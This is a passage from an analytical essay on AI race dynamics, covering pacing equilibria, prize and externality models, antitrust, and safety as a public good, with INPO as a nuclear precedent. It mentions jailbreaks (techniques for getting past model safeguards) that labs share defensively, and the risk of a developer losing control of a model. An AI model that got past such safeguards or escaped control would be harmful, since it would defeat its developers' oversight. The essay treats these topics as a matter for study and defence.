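| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt | 56% |

With this simple choice, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk was between about 13% and 51%, and no group was in that range. But players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which brought back the temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe once against an always-safe rival would win by half a step, with less than a 7% chance of a setback. That player could expect about 103 points instead of 59. Real developers can also skip some precautions without abandoning safety altogether, so models with only two speeds may make restraint look more stable than it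 is.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the hypotheses that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than those in the other groups.

In an unplanned analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This resembles Tit for Tat and suggests that one player's haste can spread to the other. But copying a rival can make sense in both a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the result doesn't show which game people thought they were playing.

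The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both had played safely, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but whether this result was statistically significant depended on whether the analysis accounted for their first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimates suggested that being behind made the player less likely to choose Unsafe. Setbacks in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas much of the concern about AI is that one developer's haste endangers everyone.

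In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Each model's play was less varied than people's. They tested one model's understanding in detail, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it nearly always recalled the rules but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

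## Can rival AI developers slow down without a binding rule?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of AI capabilities until safety research and institutions catch up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

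A company can refuse to pause alone and still ask everyone to pause together without contradicting itself, but that position fits both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether a company would slow down once the others had, and no company has yet faced that choice.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge about safety controls. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of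 the board should oversee all of it.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, penalties or limits on the speed of AI development, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and reports that Amodei called it only "a start". Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a public campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

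So nobody is about to force these companies to slow down. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether the companies could do so voluntarily.

### When pacing can enforce itself

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that the world can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and moving further above the threshold never lowers that risk and may raise it.

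A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at the smaller rate *β* with its rival's. When both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*. When both *pace*, that is, stay level with the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5. They leave the unit of time open. If it is ten years, profits grow by 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace. By pacing together, each firm gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth, which is worthwhile if racing would bring a risk of disaster above 5% a year.

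A firm that slows down alone gives up more. Its own slower progress costs it 10 points of growth a year, and it gets nothing back from its rival, which keeps racing. These two costs are the model's two cutoffs:

**(1 − _g_)(_α_ − _β_) = 0.5 and (1 − _g_)_α_ = 1,**

or 5% and 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh compare them with the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly as the real risk, which may grow as the race goes on. With their discount rate, which comes to 30% a year here, the firms face these choices:

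| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 years of current profit | 4.00 | Racing |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 4.00 | Either |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 4.00 | Pacing |

The firms count only their own lost profits. At 3% they are in a deadlock, and at 9% they are in a stag hunt. At 12% a firm with a lead would slow down for a while even if its rival never did.

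In the middle range, whether a leader should slow down voluntarily depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 9% and one firm is exactly at the threshold, a year ahead of its rival. If it races, it can expect 3.45 years of current profit. If it slows to the threshold's pace, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit if the rival then keeps to the same pace, but only 3.40 if the rival keeps racing, because the leader has given up its head start for a brief period of safety.

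This version of the model has no prisoner's dilemma because each firm sees the other's progress and can respond at once. A firm that cheats gains almost nothing before its rival starts racing too, unlike in the ordinary repeated game. So where mutual racing is a credible threat, pacing can last if and only if both firms prefer it to racing.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because keeping to the threshold then means giving up less growth. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4% a year, and a constant 3% hazard would become high enough to support pacing. But when risk rises steadily with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

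The firms' starting point also matters. If they are already above the threshold, a pause doesn't remove the risk straight away, because the systems they have built are still dangerous. With a constant 9% hazard and the other figures above, two level firms would pause if safety could catch up within about 15 months, and both would race if it would take longer. Amodei's call assumes that safety is already behind, so waiting may make a voluntary slowdown harder to reach.

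### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may learn of an advance only months later. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their analysis as a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly starts racing builds a lead throughout the delay and keeps it after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

With a constant hazard and the same figures as before, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can last:

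| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 5.5% a year | 5 months |
| 6% a year | 11 months |
| 7% a year | 2 years |
| 9% a year | 6 years |
| 10% a year or more | No limit |

These delays look comfortable only because the unit of time is ten years. If growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the limits in the first four rows would be about two weeks, a month, ten weeks and seven months. Some companies could plausibly hide a model for that long.

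Beyond the limit, each firm gains by cheating, so secrecy has turned their stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR track it. The evaluator wouldn't need any power to punish a firm that cheated, because the rival would punish it by responding.

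The accord's audits could serve this purpose if rivals learned what the auditors found, but the companies did not agree to publish the results. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new White House task force has since told AI companies to report incidents. Incident reports show when something has gone wrong, but they don't show how far ahead a company's internal models are.

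### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Gan models three AI companies during a "takeoff" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

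Slower research gives the labs more time to learn about safety before they reach each level of capability, but it also leaves the world exposed to danger for longer at each level. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks over the whole takeoff. When the labs race, one more month of delay would lower that sum by 0.083, or 8.3%. The labs still don't wait, even though waiting costs each of them only 0.25% a month in discounted profits.

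One obstacle to slowing down is an externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the profits of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss. A month of delay therefore has to remove three times as much danger (0.75%) before a lab thinks it worthwhile as it would if the lab counted the whole loss.

The rest of the answer is competition for a commercial prize, which makes up half the industry's value at the end of the takeoff. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. For *N* labs with discount rate *r*, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the danger by at least

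**_Nr_ + _κ_(_N_ − 1)_π_,**

where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value and *κ* measures how much each month of head start improves the odds. With three labs, an *r* of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half, the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. A common rule that sets one research share for every lab removes both problems. The labs together bear the whole loss, and since they arrive at the same time, speed wins none of them the prize. They keep slowing down until another month is worth only 0.25%.

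Gan also works out what happens if only one of the two causes is present:

| What speeds the labs up | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize and the externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize alone | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The externality alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

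Which cause matters more depends on which is removed first. Removing the prize first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from removing both. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the reduction for the prize. The prize's average share is 65%. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of the prize.

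The common rule in the last row is close to a ban on capability research. Progress continues in the model only because computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually supports a lot of research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it could achieve would be 47%. That figure is perhaps a better guide to what a politically realistic rule could achieve in this scenario.

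### One careful lab

If one lab cuts its capability research to the common rule's 0.06% and the other two remain free to choose, those two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction from binding all three labs to the rule. The restrained lab also gives up most of its chance at the prize. These figures support Anthropic's argument that pausing alone achieves little, though it does lower the risk by 18 percentage points.

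In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps anyway, but speed up if it is comparatively small. The main scenario is exactly on the boundary between these two cases.

The accord wouldn't slow the race, since it doesn't change what a lab gains from speed, but it could make the race safer. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, slightly lower than if one lab nearly stopped its capability research. The labs would cancel part of the benefit by racing harder, raising capability research to 75% of their computing power. With the same safety spending and a common rule, the risk would be 4%. But the companies never promised to spend 25% on safety, and it's hard to guess how much the audits will raise their safety spending.

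Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the prize through research. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh the full danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. The labs would slow down as much as they would under the common rule, without any limit on their research.

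Full publication is quite different from the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. An evaluator can report how capable a secret model is without explaining how to build it. Full publication would reveal the method to everyone, including foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out, and people who want to misuse it. Labs could also publish late or keep some research private, which would partly restore the race. Gan's result is useful mainly for identifying what drives the race, and I would not treat it as a plan.

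### Which results depend on the assumptions

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. The importance of the prize is also partly assumed, because Gan started from the premise that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and then chose the value of a head start that would make them do so.

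Some results change a lot with these inputs:

| Change to the main scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A head start is worth half as much | Research falls to 8%, and risk to 49% |
| A head start is worth twice as much | Research rises to 95%, and risk to 81% |
| Two labs instead of three | Research falls to 11%, and risk to 53% |
| Four or five labs | Research rises to 95%, and risk to 81% |
| Takeoff at racing speed lasts 36 months, not 18 | A common rule stretches it to 84 months, with a 4% risk |
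| Risk at racing speed is 25%, not 75% | The prize explains 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if second |

In the last row, at a 25% risk, the prize explains 44% of the gap on average, so the externality becomes the larger cause. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough to push labs past the assumed 50%, so the prize is no longer needed to explain the race. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the danger at 5–10%. Those estimates should be lower than the model's figure because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff, but many researchers may still doubt the main scenario.

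The finding that a common rule does much more than one lab's restraint is more reliable, because it follows from the structure of the problem and doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A lab acting alone controls only the danger from its own work and leaves the prize to its rivals.

### Why the two models disagree

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to follow the common rule would fail because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a pledge can last without outside enforcement. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether labs can respond to each other. Gan's labs choose their research share only once, as in a one-shot dilemma, so they cannot reward or punish each other. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and adjust all the time, as in a repeated dilemma. Gan accepts that letting labs respond to each other's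 leads could change the results.

Real developers are somewhere in between. They revise their plans every few months and pay close attention to what their rivals release, so it is too pessimistic to assume that each makes a single unchangeable choice. But there are more than two developers, and they can't see each other's internal models. They also disagree about the danger, so the most optimistic of them may prompt the others to race.

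Voluntary restraint therefore seems possible, but only if companies see a serious threat to their own profits and can quickly find out when a rival speeds up. The second condition is easier to create, and creating it requires much less from a government than limiting research would.

Foreign developers are a further difficulty because a domestic agreement doesn't bind them. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), examines restraint between two countries and warns that domestic pacing rules can raise the global risk. It also finds that a pause gets harder to keep the longer it lasts. Chips keep accumulating while research stands still, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the growth rates in Gan's model of the labs, an advance that takes a year today would take about four months after a two-year pause, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond.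 In the companion paper, an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a cheating country's lead would have to reach about seven months or more to be decisive.

### A slowdown or a cartel?

Critics of pacing, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The models give this objection some support. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits, as a cartel would, and leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI. In the main scenario, having fewer labs also slows the race, which an established company could cite to argue for keeping newcomers out.

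Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on how it works. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits at the threshold while the follower races to catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A limit that applied only to the most advanced models would have a similar effect. Expensive licences for every developer would instead protect the largest companies, which could most easily afford them. Self-regulation carries the same risk. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the administration may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could write rules that suit its founders.

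A private agreement to slow down could also be illegal. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, arguing that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

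American lawyers broadly agree on the outline of antitrust law. A company may slow down by itself, and rivals may jointly ask the government for a rule and then obey it. Similar public statements by rivals do not by themselves prove an agreement. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors on prices or output without looking closely at their benefits. They are more lenient towards joint research and technical standards, where they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks this leaves room to distinguish standards for safety and pacing from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

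An agreement to slow research is legally riskier. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the companies settled. AI developers could argue that their delay would protect the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court held that competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is unsafe.

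In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed formally exempting AI companies from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on sharing information about internal models could be particularly useful. Rivals that tell each other directly about unreleased products risk being suspected of collusion, so it would probably be safer for each to report to an independent evaluator or a government agency, which could then announce whether any of them had moved ahead.

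## Is AI safety a public good that developers leave to one another?

Even developers that agreed on a speed would have to decide who does the work of making AI safe. Much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, which is why many call AI safety a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, examine how useful that idea is by comparing AI with climate change, nuclear safety and global health. It fits some kinds of safety much better than others:

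| Kind of safety | Excludable? | Rival? | How contributions combine | Would a few large firms free-ride? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a product reliable | Yes | No | Each firm improves its own | No, because customers pay for it |
| Published safety research | No | No | One breakthrough is enough, while evidence adds up | Yes, though a large firm may fund some alone |
| Preventing accidents | No | No | They add up | Yes |
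| Blocking misuse | No | No | Weakest link | Mainly if they expect another firm to be careless |
| The industry's reputation | Not within the industry | Yes | One bad accident can ruin it | Yes, especially newcomers |
| Plans for handling a disaster | Partly | No | The plans have to fit together | Yes |

Strictly speaking, a reliable product is a club good, like subscription television, but developers can charge for it as they would for a private good. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) points out that banks hesitate to use chatbots for important work because chatbots invent facts. The first company to solve that problem would gain a large advantage, so competition encourages this kind of safety.

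Once a company publishes its safety research, rivals can read it for free, and a way to detect deception in one company's models may well work on another's. Some research serves both safety and commercial purposes. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. It began partly as safety research, but it later helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

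How much one developer's care protects everyone depends on the danger. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model, which would be disastrous for everyone. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk, that chance falls to 7.8%, and its care helps whatever the others do. But if a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon, and four companies' models refuse while the fifth company's model helps, the terrorist will use the fifth.

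*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that Anthropic reserved the option to lower a required safeguard if another developer reached the same level of capability without it. This is reasonable for safeguards against misuse, which achieve little when people can get the same help from another developer's model. But a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to lower safeguards against accidents, because it doesn't make a company's own models any safer.

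### Would one developer pay?

Olson's test is whether one member's share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose one developer has 40% of the market and three others have 20% each. A disaster would cost the world $1 trillion, and the developers would bear $100 billion of that in proportion to their market shares. Each safety research project costs $100 million. The first cuts the chance of disaster by 0.6 percentage points, the second by half as much as the first, the third by a third as much, and so on.

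The largest developer would lose $40 billion in a disaster, so the first project is worth $240 million to it, the second $120 million and the third only $80 million. It pays for the first two. Each smaller developer would have paid for the first project if nobody else had, because that project is worth $120 million to it, but none of them adds a project once the largest has paid for two.

| Who decides | Loss they count | Projects worth funding | Total cost | Cut in the chance of disaster |
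|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer alone | $40 billion | 2 | $200 million | 0.9 points |
| All four developers together | $100 billion | 6 | $600 million | 1.5 points |
| Everyone a disaster would harm | $1 trillion | 60 | $6 billion | 2.8 points |

The developers are a privileged group in Olson's sense, since some research gets done without any agreement. If they cooperated fully through a joint fund, they would pay for three times as many projects. That would still be only a tenth of the projects that are worthwhile for the world, because nine-tenths of the loss would fall outside the industry.

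These figures are invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem with real harms. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as people whose faces appear in fake intimate images, so companies may have too little reason to prevent them.

If the four developers were equal, the first project would be worth $150 million to each and the second only $75 million. They would be in a game of chicken over the first project, which could delay research they all want.

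Making developers liable for the harm they cause would lead them to take more of it into account, but only up to the amount they can pay. In 2025 Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion claim could bankrupt several AI start-ups, though not Google or Microsoft. But Trout thought competition distorted developers' choices at least as much as the prospect of bankruptcy did.

### What developers contribute

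Comparable figures for what each developer spends on safety are hard to find, partly because safety work overlaps with making a better product. The indirect evidence suggests that developers neglect the risk of rare catastrophes. Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after releasing a model. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

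In a survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% thought safety research should have a higher priority. They were more likely to say "much" higher when the question's examples of safety research left out everyday problems such as biased decisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's grades for companies' planning against existential risks from future AI. The highest grade in the summer of 2025 was Anthropic's D, while Google DeepMind got a D minus and OpenAI an F. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may grade harshly.

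The figures for joint spending are clearer. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body that Amazon and Meta later joined. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports revenue of $2 million in the first of those years and $3 million in the second. The forum's founders and several philanthropists also set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2 million to 11 in its second. According to an estimate that Trout cites, OpenAI alone spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, which is more than the whole fund each day on average.

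Small grants can still produce useful public goods. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of how well a model can help with difficult laboratory work on viruses, and safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions more than 100 proposals for the 11 grants in the second round. Some of the proposals were presumably weak, but the companies could easily have afforded to fund more.

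The Forum may have achieved more by sharing information. In March 2025 its members agreed to warn one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Companies outside the agreement don't receive these warnings, so the information is a club good and access to it is a selective incentive to join. The Forum now plans to try sharing with other developers, which would protect more people but weaken that incentive. Outsiders can't check how much the members hold back.

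The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* also proposes a common scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is, and invites comments until December 21, 2026. Without a shared scale, companies may rate the same jailbreak differently and fix minor problems before serious ones. This is an easy coordination problem because a company has little to gain by using a different scale from everyone else.

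So far, developers have cooperated roughly as the theory predicts. They work together where they can exclude outsiders or where a standard sustains itself, and they put little money into goods that anyone can use.

### Pooling research, plans and losses

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) proposes closer cooperation between companies, including joint tests, shared reports of near-misses and shared computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. Such tests can find problems that a company's own staff miss, and cooperation could let smaller developers run tests they could not otherwise afford. Uncertainty about how antitrust law applies may discourage some of this work.

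Mengesha is more concerned with what happens after prevention fails. A company that prepares for a crisis bears the cost, while the benefits spread across hospitals, power companies and the public. Plans made separately may also conflict. Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure companies and government agencies would each file their plans for given emergencies, and a public authority would look for gaps. Companies with good plans could get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and companies that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond. These selective incentives might make the proposal work better than an appeal to share plans voluntarily.

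Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the government to require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If five members split a $20 billion loss equally, each pays $4 billion no matter who caused the accident, so each has a reason to make sure the others are careful. The mutual could also fund safety research that no single member would pay for.

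The same arrangement reduces the careless company's own loss from $20 billion to $4 billion, so it could make members less careful. To prevent this, the mutual would have to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more. It would cover losses only up to a limit, so much of the harm from a very large disaster would still fall on other people.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for this is the US nuclear industry. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The utilities realised that they were "hostages of each other", because another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. According to Fox's opinion piece in the Hawaii Reporter, Bill Lee, the head of Duke Power, warned that the industry was only as strong as its weakest link. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect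 their plants and spread good practice.

Peer pressure alone was not enough. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, after which it gained more authority, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. INPO's ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance, and its pressure can lead to a shutdown. A utility must also join INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer. INPO once leaked damaging information about a plant's owner to the federal regulator, which led to the removal of two senior executives.

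Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO, and that the chair of the federal regulator calls INPO's inspections far more intrusive than the government's own. Safety improved greatly, but the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement is not all due to INPO.

AI has few of the conditions that helped INPO succeed:

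| What supports INPO | Is there an equivalent in AI? |
|---|---|
| Insurance that requires membership | No; the new AI policies mostly cover small and medium product failures |
| A regulator that can revoke a plant's licence | No; US developers need no licence to run a model |
| An accident that frightened the whole industry | Not yet |
| Members that mostly served separate areas | No; developers compete for the same customers |
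| Savings from fewer shutdowns | Partly, where safer models are also more reliable |

Utilities did not compete with one another, so a utility could explain how it had prevented a breakdown without losing customers. But an AI developer that explains how it made a model more reliable may help a rival win customers.

INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Others were considering it, and insurers may eventually push them to join. But a start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose from damage to the industry's reputation, and it has not yet benefited from INPO's advice. New AI developers are in a similar position.

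A shared reputation can lead companies to hide problems as well as prevent them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other utilities pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. INPO's reports are confidential, which may make plant managers more candid but leaves the public dependent on the regulator.

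*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation the weakest, because a company's assurances mean little without an outside body to verify them. It defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier. An AI version of INPO with real independence could therefore do better, but the nuclear precedent suggests it would need the backing of an insurer and a regulator. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), likewise attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government action.

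### When rivals copy the leader

Discoveries that make AI more capable spread as well. Rivals read published research, hire one another's staff and train their own models on the leader's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model and train a small open model from Meta on them. The resulting model, Alpaca, gave answers similar to the OpenAI model's on many everyday requests, though later work at Berkeley found that such imitations copied a model's style much better than its accuracy.

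Copying reduces the first-mover advantage. Suppose a developer can finish a model early by spending an extra $5 billion, and then earns an extra $1 billion a month until a rival catches up. If that takes a year, the developer earns an extra $12 billion by rushing. If rivals can copy the model in three months, it earns only $3 billion, which is less than rushing cost. Copying therefore has the same effect as a promise to share the prize, but doesn't depend on the leader keeping its word. Gan models the extreme case, full publication.

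This reason alone doesn't justify welcoming copying, because copying gives more companies dangerous capabilities, and the least careful of them determines how well the world is protected against misuse. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards. The leader can respond by publishing less and keeping its best models for internal use, which makes its progress harder for rivals to see and a slowdown harder to sustain. And if a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, a copy that arrives after three months would be too late to discourage racing.

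Ideally, developers would share safety findings widely and keep dangerous methods to themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies some safety research that companies would benefit from sharing. But a method for controlling a model often also makes it more useful.

### Who organises politically

Developers won't take most of the harm to outsiders into account unless governments make them, and the industry is better placed to influence governments than the public is. In 2025 Meta spent about $26 million lobbying the US federal government, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

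The public is worried but mostly unorganised. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In Olson's theory, people don't organise against a tariff because each loses only a few dollars. Someone who fears an AI disaster may have far more at stake than that, yet still not donate.

Suppose a safety rule would cut each American's chance of dying in such a disaster by one percentage point, and each American values that reduction at $100,000. If a $100 donation raises the rule's chance of passing by one in ten million, the donor's own expected gain is one cent. But the total expected gain to 330 million Americans is $3.3 million. A donor who valued each dollar of other people's gains at even a hundredth of a cent would have reason to give. This may be why a few philanthropists and committed activists pay for so much of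 the campaigning on AI safety, much as Oliver and Marwell's theory of critical mass would suggest.

The industry is also divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger AI safeguards. As with sugar growers and confectioners, concentrated interests can be on both sides of an issue. Voters can still influence politicians, but only if enough of them care about AI more than the other issues on the ballot.

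## Are firms that adopt AI caught in a commons problem?

Firms that buy AI may have a collective action problem separate from the race among developers. A firm that replaces workers with AI cuts its costs, but workers are also customers, so if many firms do this they may all lose sales. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, published in March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model this problem and conclude that competing firms will automate more than is good for their own profits, even if every manager foresees the problem.

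### A saving for one firm, a loss for all

Suppose several identical firms sell to the same customers, many of whom work for them. Paying a person to do a task costs $100 and using AI costs $30, so automating the task saves $70. The displaced worker replaces $30 of the lost wage with other income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on these firms' products, so the firms lose $35 in sales, spread evenly among them. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first task to $100 for the last.

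In units of the wage, the saving *s* is 0.7, the lost sales *ℓ* are 0.35, and *k*, which measures how steeply the cost of integration rises, is 1. A firm that has automated a share *α* of its tasks pays *kα* to integrate the next one. If there are *N* firms, it bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales, so it stops when *s* − *ℓ*/*N* = *kα*, or

**_α_ = (_s_ − _ℓ_/_N_)/_k_.**

Someone running all the firms together would count the whole of *ℓ* and stop at

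**_α_ = (_s_ − _ℓ_)/_k_.**

| Who decides | Share of tasks automated | Each firm's profit gain, per $100 of original wages | Workers' lost income, per $100 of original wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms jointly | 35% | $6.10 | $25 |
| Two competing firms | 52.5% | $4.60 | $37 |
| Five | 63% | $2.20 | $44 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $49 |

With very many firms, competition uses up the whole gain from automating. Suppose five firms have each automated 35% of their tasks. If one of them automates another task, it saves $70, pays $35 to integrate the AI and loses $7 in sales, so it gains $28. The other four lose $7 each, or $28 in total. Any further automation costs the other four more than the automating firm gains.

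Customers' spending resembles Hardin's pasture because every firm draws on it and can reduce it. But unlike a herder, a firm in this model has the same best choice whatever its rivals do, so strategically the firms are closer to the thousand fish farms on the lake.

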